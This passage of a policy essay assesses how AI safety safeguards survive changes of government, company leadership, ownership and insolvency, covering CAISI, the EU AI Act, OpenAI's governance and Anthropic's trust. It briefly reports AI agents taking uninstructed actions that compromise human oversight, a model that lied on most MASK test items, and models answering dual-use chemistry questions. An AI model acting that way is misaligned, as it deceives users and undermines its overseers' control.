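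Technical work continued under the new name. On 16 October, the centre, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that arise while developers train or test AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* called this the first government effort of its kind. Under the guidance, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused by feeding the agent hidden instructions, because it covers only cases where the agent itself departed from its task.

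Scale AI, a data company, also published DualChem that month. The test measures how much AI models help people with chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale developed it under a partnership with the centre that the two announced in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The test has 600 questions, and Scale has run it on roughly 30 frontier models. The best models were correct about 67% of the time. The models usually answered questions even when they recognised that the questions could serve a harmful purpose.

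### What vanished and what survived

By autumn 2026, the parts of the 2023 regime looked like this.

| Part of the regime | What happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| The 2023 executive order and its reporting duty | Trump ended both on his first day |
| The institute's name | Changed in 2025 and again in 2026 |
| Its leaders | Three directors left, and no permanent one has served since July 2026 |
| Testing agreements | CAISI renegotiated the first two and added three more |
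| Evaluations of models | More than 40 by May 2026 |
| Published reports on those evaluations | CAISI had stopped releasing them by August 2026 |
| Technical staff | Some left, while others carried on under the new names |

The new administration ended the parts of the regime that it had campaigned against and could remove with little effort. Repealing Biden's order took one signature and kept a promise to voters. Renaming the institute was also easy, and it signalled a new direction without reducing capacity.

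Testing survived because it was still useful to people who disliked regulation. The government wanted to know what the models could do, both for its own cyber defence and to judge how American AI compared with China's. Developers also had reasons to cooperate, and OpenAI asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. Another agency would have struggled to replace the staff's skills quickly, and the operation cost only $10 million a year.

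Luck may also have played a part. If Mythos had come two years later, the administration might have let the institute decline by then. CAISI could hardly have done 40 evaluations in the few weeks between Mythos and the May announcement, so some were done earlier, but the total does not show how many were done between Trump's return and Mythos.

Survival was also incomplete. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes a small office whose acting director also runs its parent institute. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political appointees could alter or soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

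The end of public reporting matters most to people outside the government, who can no longer see what the centre found, even though officials can still examine new models. An assessor who checked only whether testing continued would have missed that loss. It is better to record the office, its technical work and its public reporting separately, because a new government can keep any one of them without the others.

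### The European Union's moving dates

A safeguard can be postponed even after a legislature has written it into law. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and most of these duties were due to take effect in August 2026. On 7 May, Jordamøn reports, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. The negotiators left in place the Act's separate framework for scrutinising the most powerful models.

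The political mood in Brussels had changed without a change of government, so the comparison with Washington is inexact but still useful. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty in a day, while amending the AI Act took six months of rushed work and needed agreement between the European Parliament and the member states. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied to take industrial AI out of the Act, with support from France and Italy, and the talks nearly collapsed over how to treat that sector. The duties remain in the law, so their opponents would have to win another vote to stop them from taking effect.

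The official reason for the delay, that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready, was a good one. Even so, the delay creates a commitment problem for the next deadline. Companies that prepared early for August 2026 spent money sooner than they had to, while those that waited lost nothing. If companies now expect another postponement, fewer will prepare for December 2027, and their lack of preparation will become an argument for postponing again.

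An assessor should enter a duty's start date as a separate item on the dependency list. Statutes can be hard to repeal but fairly easy to postpone, and a duty protects no one until it starts. Unfinished work, such as missing standards, often makes a start date easy to move, so the assessor should also ask who has to finish that work and whether they gain from finishing late.

### The president's power to remove regulators

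Congress could try to protect AI safety by making an independent commission responsible for it, the kind of agency that Lewis's work seems to favour. For 90 years, American law let Congress bar the president from removing members of some commissions except "for cause", which usually meant inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

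On 29 June 2026, the court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The case began when Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, despite the statute that protected her. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of other commissions at will.

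The ruling depends on what counts as executive power. The court declined to define it fully, but held that an agency exercises it when carrying out a mandate from Congress against private parties. Issuing binding rules for companies, deciding cases against them and suing them on behalf of the United States all qualify. An AI regulator that could license models or fine developers would almost certainly do some of these things, so the president could dismiss its leaders.

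A commission that only tested models and published the results might still have some independence from the president, because it would not force any company to do anything. Before *Slaughter*, the court had recognised an exception for expert commissions without substantial executive power. But that exception came from *Humphrey's Executor*, and the majority declared that anything left of that case was overruled, so it is unclear whether the exception survives. Congress may therefore have to choose between an AI agency with strong powers and one with some chance of independence.

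The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is the clearest case in which the court has upheld protection from removal. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, saying he had reason to believe she had made false statements on mortgage agreements. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day as *Slaughter*, the court upheld the governors' protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". In her *Slaughter* dissent, Justice Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. A new AI regulator could not claim a long history as grounds for the same protection.

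These rulings make Lewis's evidence harder to apply. He studied agencies that existed between 1946 and 1997, when *Humphrey's Executor* was still good law. The president still cannot abolish an agency that Congress created by statute, or cancel its legal duties, so insulated agencies may survive as often as before. But a new president can now replace the people who decide whether to enforce those duties, so an AI commission could count as surviving in data like Lewis's even if it had stopped acting against developers.

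The Congressional Research Service lists several ways Congress could still limit a president's influence. It could require the Senate to confirm more officials, set the procedures an agency must follow, require a quorum, or require a supermajority for important votes. On a commission divided between the parties, a supermajority rule would require the president's appointees to win at least one vote from the other side.

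These rules can stop a regulator from misusing its powers, but they cannot make it use them. A president who wants an idle regulator could dismiss enough members to deprive it of a quorum. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for much of 2025 because Trump had dismissed one of its members, Gwynne Wilcox, and too few remained. An AI commission without a quorum would block model releases if developers needed its vote to go ahead, but would leave them free to release if its vote were needed to stop them.

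*Slaughter* may also affect lower-ranking government staff. The court did not settle whether the president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", whom agency heads appoint, and the Congressional Research Service says the ruling could affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants. CAISI's technical staff were among the parts of the regime that lasted from one administration to the next, but if those protections weaken, a future president could remove them as easily as Trump replaced their directors.

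### Turnover as a means of repair

A weakness in the case for making safeguards hard to change is that elections can also bring in people who want better ones. In the November 2026 midterms, for example, Democrats won at least 260 of the 435 House seats, the largest majority for either party in more than 30 years (Lee, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, 2026). They also won 56 of the 100 Senate seats (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026). High prices, the Iran war and corruption did most to turn voters against Trump, but Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash.

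Public opinion also favours repair. Wiblin cites figures showing that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Members of both parties have backed some form of AI legislation, and three bills to regulate frontier AI are before members of Congress.

The president can veto any of them. After the elections, Trump told The New York Times, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us", according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house. The calculation below assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the override.

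| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| End a filibuster (a delaying tactic) in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 28 to 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

The range for the House reflects two races that nobody had called by 4 December. Overriding a veto is harder in the Senate, because Democrats would need votes from a quarter of its 44 Republicans. Trump can sustain a veto with 34 senators even if every member of the House votes against him. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but that a bill able to survive a veto might have to be too weak to be much use.

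So a party that wins Congress in a landslide can repair only part of the regime while the president objects. But Congress can still put money for CAISI into bills that a president finds hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Senators can question nominees for senior jobs and reject those they distrust. Committees can make company staff testify under oath about tests that developers never published. More money and public hearings would address two of the centre's most obvious weaknesses, its tiny budget and its silence since the summer, but they would not restore a duty on developers to report.

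Trump's record is another example of repair. His administration repealed Biden's order in January 2025, but within eighteen months it had gone back to testing frontier models, without a change of government. Judging the regime by the repeal alone would have been too pessimistic. But the administration could return to testing so quickly only because the institute still had staff, agreements and experience. If it had closed the institute in 2025, signing an order in June 2026 would not have produced people who knew how to test a model for cyberattack skills.

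Assessors should therefore ask how long each loss would take to reverse, as well as how likely it is. A president can reissue an order in a day, but rebuilding a team of evaluators might take years. If a developer released the weights of a dangerous model in the meantime, nobody could get all the copies back. A safeguard that lapses every few years can be tolerable if a new government can restore it quickly and little irreversible harm is likely during the gap. AI is advancing so fast that a four-year gap looks much worse now than it would have in 2015.

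The veto would protect a strong safety law too, once passed. Repealing it would take two-thirds of both houses if the president supported the law. Even if the president opposed the law, repeal would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, although Congress could still refuse to fund it. Justice Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that the same vote thresholds apply to taking back an agency's powers. If Congress gives a regulator broad authority and later regrets it, the president at the time will probably veto any attempt to withdraw it.

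The same protection would make mistakes in the law harder to correct, and in a field that moves this fast there would be some. Biden's order identified the largest models mainly by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models that matter. Congress could write the duty to test into law and let an agency update the threshold. That would make the law easier to correct, but it would also let a hostile president's appointees set the threshold so high that no model had to be tested.

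## Testing a regime against the breakup, takeover or failure of a developer

A developer can change as much as a government does, and on no fixed schedule. An assessor needs to test the regime separately against a fight over who leads the company, a mass departure of safety staff, a change of owners, and insolvency. For each, the assessor asks which of the developer's promises would bind whoever takes over, and who could enforce them.

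The answer depends mainly on the legal form of the promise. In American law it looks roughly like this.

| Form of promise | After new leaders or shareholders arrive | After a sale of the models alone | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State law, such as SB 53 | Still binds | Binds the buyer only if the law covers that buyer | The state attorney general |
| Signed agreement | Usually still binds | Stays with the seller unless the buyer takes it on | The other party |
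| Company charter | Binds until people with enough votes amend it | Stays with the seller | Directors and some shareholders |
| Published safety framework | Binds until the new leaders rewrite it | Stays with the seller | California, for large developers that break their own framework; otherwise usually nobody |

A sale of the models alone is the worst case, because the buyer gets the dangerous asset and can avoid taking on most of the developer's promises. But a promise can also fail while remaining legally intact, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

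### The fight over OpenAI's leadership

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's board kept control. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chair, resigned the same day.

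Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, while the directors appointed one interim chief executive and then another. On Monday, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. Sutskever signed too, although he had voted for the dismissal.

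The directors gave in late on Tuesday night, and Altman returned. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined. In March 2024 a law firm hired by the new board concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

No court questioned the directors' right to dismiss Altman, but that right covered only his job. To run OpenAI afterwards, the directors also needed researchers to keep working, Microsoft to provide data centres and investors to provide money, and all of them were free to stop.

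OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman because they preferred the company under someone else, with its staff still in place, to the company under him. The staff letter removed that option, so they had to choose between keeping Altman and losing both him and most of the staff. Toner had reportedly told executives that the company's collapse could be consistent with its mission. That would be easier to defend if the research would have stopped with the company. But the staff who left would have continued it at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and answered to ordinary shareholders.

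Employees had several reasons to sign. Many trusted Altman, the board had told them almost nothing, and they were expecting a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Signing also became safer as others signed, and once nearly everyone had threatened to leave, it was riskier to stay.

The directors made their task harder by acting in secret. Toner later explained that they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out, so they warned almost nobody. As a result, they had no agreement with Microsoft, no permanent successor ready and no evidence they were willing to make public.

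A board may still be able to remove the head of an AI company. Boards dismiss chief executives every year without a revolt, and a better prepared board might have succeeded at OpenAI. The staff may even have been right about who should run the company. Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. An assessor doesn't need to accept that broader conclusion to ask, about every power on the dependency list, what its holder would need from other people the day after using it, and that question is enough for the assessment.

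### The loss of OpenAI's safety team

A mass departure of safety staff can do more harm to a particular safeguard than a boardroom fight, though it attracts less attention. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power that the company had secured by that date, over the next four years.

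The promise was smaller than it sounded, because the 20% referred to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the team's allocation stayed at a fifth of that total while the company's computing power doubled every year, the team's share would fall to 10% after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three. OpenAI also set no schedule for handing over the computing power and named nobody to check that it did.

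People familiar with the team's work told Fortune in May 2024 that it never received the promised share. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, less than a year into the four-year project, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term risks of AGI at OpenAI had left by August.

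Nobody could enforce the pledge. The team was part of OpenAI, so it could not sue for its chips, and OpenAI had signed no contract about them with an outsider. The best witnesses to the breach were departing staff, but under OpenAI's exit agreements they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after the news site Vox exposed them in May 2024. SB 53 has since given staff who assess catastrophic risks some protection from retaliation, which they can enforce in court themselves.

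Leike moved to Anthropic, and John Schulman, who had taken over OpenAI's alignment research, followed him in August. The field kept their skills, but that helps little if a regime relies on each developer to check its own models. An assessor can ask how many resignations would stop a safeguard and how long replacing those people would take. For a pledge of money or chips, the assessor can also check whether it has an amount, a date and an outside recipient who could complain.

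### OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

Outsiders had more time to respond to OpenAI's next upheaval, a restructuring planned in 2024 that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit with charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states could object. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

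Both attorneys general pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. In October it turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The main conditions were these:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' profits.
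- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not join the corporation's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the information that its directors receive.

OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) that neither side can end alone, and a San Francisco court settles any disputes under it. OpenAI must give 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change of mission or any material cut in its special voting rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. The corporation also needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell material assets.

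This is a great improvement on the compute pledge because an outsider now has a contract it can enforce in court. It still has gaps. The attorneys general are entitled to notice of a deal but can't veto it, so after 21 days one who disliked it would have to sue. Attorneys general are elected in both states, and a later one could agree to release OpenAI from the memorandum. The nonprofit can also choose to give up its special shares. The two boards overlap so much that Delaware counted it as a concession for two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the corporation's board.

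Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try to impose its will in November 2023, which complicates his argument, but its defeat arguably supports his conclusion better than if it had never tried.

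The conditions strengthen the nonprofit's legal authority, but the directors did not lack this authority in 2023. Employees can still leave together. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until a panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its exclusive hold on OpenAI's cloud computing, so a future board could turn to other suppliers, but OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

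The safety committee's power to halt a release may be more useful than the power to dismiss a chief executive. Halting a release is a smaller step, and staff are less likely to resign over a delayed model than over the dismissal of a leader they admire, so the committee could do it without putting the whole company at risk.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but by default only shareholders can elect or remove such a company's directors. Anthropic therefore created an unusual shareholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described as the company's main innovation. Under the design in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), five trustees with no financial stake would hold a special class of stock, Class T, and elect a majority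 of the board within four years. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and made it possible to amend. Normally, a change would need agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. A "failsafe" also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not publish the numbers.

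For three years, outsiders could not tell how easily shareholders could override the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, LessWrong writer loops (2026) found no override in the company charter as it stood before the share offering, so the mechanism had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. The trust's terms were still secret on 22 October 2026, when the company was already seeking investors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal report.

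The trust's majority was also weaker in practice. It was entitled to elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been empty since May. That left three directors on each side and, as loops pointed out, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. His own vote could therefore have stopped the trust's directors from overruling him that summer.

On 26 October, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the exhibits include the agreements governing the trust and the founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the trust elects a majority of the board. The filing also describes a second centre of power, a company that the seven co-founders own together. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*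 (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes most of the share classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it decides | When the votes lapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects a majority of the board | No end date |
| F (one share) | The co-founders' company | 50.1% of votes on most other matters, including the remaining directors | When fewer than three founders have been members for 90 days |
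| A | The public, founders and other investors | The other 49.9% | No end date |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | When the holder joins a rival |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Has no votes, but becomes Class A if an unaffiliated buyer acquires it |

The trust's board majority depends on a seventh director, who could break a tie. The trust elects three directors outright and nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an automated digest of news reports. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, will sit on that committee. The Standard's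 *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) noted that Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on the committee but exempts companies that a single shareholder controls, and that Anthropic counts as one because of the trust.

The override also takes a new form. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If the trust's directors tried to dismiss Dario Amodei, they would need the seventh director's vote, and even if they got it, the founders could appeal to the staff. OpenAI's employees won by threatening to leave, but Anthropic's would have a formal say and could stay in their jobs. That makes a collapse less likely, but it also means the trust can't win a serious dispute if founders and staff are united against it.

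Employees who resign in protest and go to a rival lose their Class E votes. The shares carry no economic rights, so the loss probably wouldn't stop anyone from leaving. But if the most worried safety researchers left first, as at OpenAI in 2024, the remaining voters would be friendlier to management.

Anthropic planned for a split among its founders. If most of them can't agree on how to cast their 50.1% of the votes, those votes follow the same proportions as the public's. Stock market investors would then decide the matters that the trust does not. The structure otherwise keeps these investors out of power, so a quarrel among the seven founders could give them a good deal of influence at a particularly bad time.

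The structure is strong against a hostile takeover. Ordinary shareholders can never have more than 49.9% of the vote, and each founder keeps a say even after giving away 98% of their shares. The charter as of September also requires that the trust receive advance notice of certain events, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Once the founders' share lapses, the board will split into three groups that face election in different years, so a buyer could not replace every director at one meeting. Anthropic has told investors that all this could make an unwanted merger harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

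It is less clear that the trustees would act. Anthropic (2026) stresses that they hold no equity, which keeps the share price from influencing them but also means they lose nothing by staying passive. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and its membership fits that description. By October 2026, four of the five original trustees had left, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The fifth, the chair Neil Buddy Shah, served alongside a former head of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. They may be better at resisting pressure than AI specialists would be, but they depend more on Anthropic's staff to tell them when something is wrong.

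The share offering improved enforcement in a little-noticed way, by allowing far more people to sue the directors. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit with its public purpose, but members of the public cannot. In a private company, the plaintiffs need 2% of the shares, which would be worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard reported. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. A plaintiff would probably still lose, because courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

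### Safety frameworks that their authors rewrite

A developer can also weaken its safety framework by rewriting it, without any fight, departure or sale. The most important case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which from 2023 committed the company to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, published in February 2026. Under the previous version, the board could approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto.

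Anthropic gave two main reasons for dropping the pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not sensibly make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". A pause by only the careful developers would leave careless ones to set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that staff were under great pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. In place of the pause, Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk and a published list of safety goals. It also said it would delay a model if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

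*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks developers' safety policies, cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht. They predicted that developers would discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and computing suppliers would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. Gallagher also objects to Anthropic's response to SB 53. Just before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and the company's more detailed promises are in a policy that no law enforces.

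Both sides may be right. Karnofsky's point about pressure is convincing, and an honest risk report could be more useful than a pause that everyone has a reason to avoid triggering. But if a promise lapses when competitors behave badly, outsiders then have nothing to rely on. The pause is also a pure case of the commitment problem, because it was easy to promise in 2023, when the thresholds were far off, and hard to keep once models came near them.

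Other developers have kept the text and argued about its meaning. Gallagher gives these examples:

- OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model with "High" cyber capability. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, which it had no robust way to test.
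- Google released an improved "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 the same month. Its score on a reasoning test was 84.6%, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google at first pointed to its safety evaluation of the older model. It later said that it had done further tests.
- xAI set a limit in August 2025: it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding.

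Gallagher presents a one-sided case against the companies, and some of the disputed wording may have been unclear. But in each case the company interpreted its own rule, and no outside body could settle the question before release. SB 53 helps only a little, since the maximum fine is $1 million per violation and a developer can still rewrite a framework it finds inconvenient.

An assessor should therefore read a framework's history as well as its current text. The 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework, for instance, allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A new owner could use that clause without repealing anything.

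### Mergers and sales

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion. The sale was a mild test of whether safety arrangements survive a change of owner, because Elon Musk controlled both companies. The arrangements mostly carried over. xAI signed its testing agreement with CAISI three months after the sale, and Musk signed the White House accord in September. The sale may have made xAI safer in one respect, since a profitable parent lowers the risk of a disorderly collapse.

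xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but by May 2024 it had already given up that status, and the promise that came with it, without an announcement. CNBC reported this more than a year later. The company's owner and leader stayed the same, so an assessor who watched only for takeovers would have missed the change in its legal purpose.

What a buyer inherits depends on how it buys.

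- *Buying the shares* leaves the developer in place as the same legal person, so its contracts and legal duties continue, although some contracts let the other party leave after a change of control.
- *Merging two companies* normally passes the debts and contracts of both to the one that survives.
- *Buying the assets* lets the purchaser choose. It could take the model weights, the chips and the customer list, and decline the testing agreements.

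Statutes hold up better than voluntary frameworks when a developer breaks up, is taken over or fails. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies towards the threshold for a large developer, so acquisition by a rich parent company can only add to a developer's obligations under the law. But the law defines a frontier developer as one that trains a frontier model, so a company that bought finished weights and only ran them might not be covered.

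A buyer can also hire a developer's staff without acquiring the company. Inflection AI was one of seven developers that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff of about 70, and paid a reported $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection survived as a legal entity and its commitments remained in place, but it had little frontier work left for them to cover. Microsoft had made the same commitments, but if the new employer had not, the same people could have continued the same work without them.

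### Insolvency and model weights

No frontier developer has gone bankrupt, so this test has to rely on general law. Anthropic is a long way from insolvency. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the share offering. But its computing commitments came to about $800 billion, and it can meet them only if revenue keeps growing. A developer in that position is vulnerable to a slump, and its creditors would gain influence well before a court did. Broadcom, for example, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash rent for chips. According to Rijo, the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract defines as a breach period.

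Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a bankrupt company's managers usually keep running it while they renegotiate its debts. Under Chapter 7, a trustee sells what the company owns and pays the creditors. Either way, model weights would almost certainly count as the company's property, probably as trade secrets. Managers and trustees have a duty to get good value for creditors, and a court can approve a sale that gives the buyer the property free of most earlier claims. Managers and trustees can also reject burdensome contracts, which could include a testing agreement, leaving the other party to claim damages alongside the company's other creditors.

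Suppose two companies bid for the weights of a dangerous model, and the higher bidder has no safety framework. A judge might hesitate, but the Code has no rule favouring the safer bidder. A licence to the model would probably survive, because the Code lets licensees of trade secrets keep their rights when a bankrupt owner rejects the contract. Microsoft could rely on this if OpenAI failed. Selling the weights would not remove other copies, so the court would also have to ask who else had one.

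Public law gives some protection. The federal government could use export controls or its review of foreign investments to stop a sale abroad. A bankrupt company must still obey state law while it operates, and regulators can enforce safety rules despite the freeze on creditors' lawsuits. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the trustee of a bankrupt waste oil company tried to abandon sites contaminated with toxic chemicals. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law that protects the public from identified hazards. A state could try the same argument about an unguarded data centre or a set of weights. It would first need a law that identified the hazard, and SB 53, which mainly requires plans and reports, may not be enough.

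Congress has already addressed a similar problem for personal data. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids it to sell customers' data, the court must appoint an independent ombudsman to review any sale that would break the policy. 23andMe, a genetic testing company with about 15 million customers, went bankrupt in March 2025. The court appointed an ombudsman, more than two dozen states sued over the data, and the winning bidder, a nonprofit led by one of the founders, promised to honour the existing privacy policy. Safety frameworks have no equivalent protection. Adding one would be a modest change to the Bankruptcy Code, and it would give someone standing to ask, before a sale goes through, what will happen to a model's safeguards.

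In November 2025 Anthropic pledged to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Its reasons included research on older models, some users' attachment to them, and the possibility that the models' own interests matter morally. Storage is cheap, so the pledge should be easy to keep while the company is healthy.

The problem with Anthropic's pledge on model weights is that it ends with the company's lifetime. A change of chief executive, a sale of shares or a successful reorganisation under Chapter 11 would not end that lifetime. A merger into another company might, and liquidation would, although Delaware law continues a dissolved corporation's existence for at least three years so that it can settle its affairs. Anthropic has not said whether the weights should go to an archive, the highest bidder or nobody once the pledge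 ends.

Those who want to study old models would want the weights to survive, but anyone worried about misuse might prefer the company to destroy the dangerous ones before it stops paying its security staff. A liquidator would have to choose between these aims quickly, without instructions and while creditors waited. For the promise to outlast the company, Anthropic would have to name a custodian now, set money aside where creditors can't reach it, and decide which weights the custodian should keep and which it should delete.

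## Testing for capture by private interests

Unlike an election or a bankruptcy, capture can go unnoticed for years, because the agency keeps its name, staff and powers while its decisions drift towards what an industry wants. People also allege capture much more often than they prove it, so an assessor needs a standard of proof before looking at any particular agency.

### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory of capture in 1971, arguing that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit. Before then, economists had mostly explained regulation as an attempt to correct failing markets. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous.

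A government can forbid, compel, tax and subsidise, so every industry has something to gain from it. Politicians need votes, money and perhaps a job after they leave office. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler borrowed the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a compact group of producers can organise to supply these things more easily than a scattered public. Suppose a rule takes $2 a year from each of 100 million consumers and gives $40 million to each of five companies. No consumer would spend a day fighting over $2, but each company can afford a team of lobbyists.

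Stigler tested the theory on the truck weight limits that American states set in the 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks competed with them, while farmers with trucks wanted high ones. He found that limits tended to be higher where farmers had more trucks, and where railways carried goods over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

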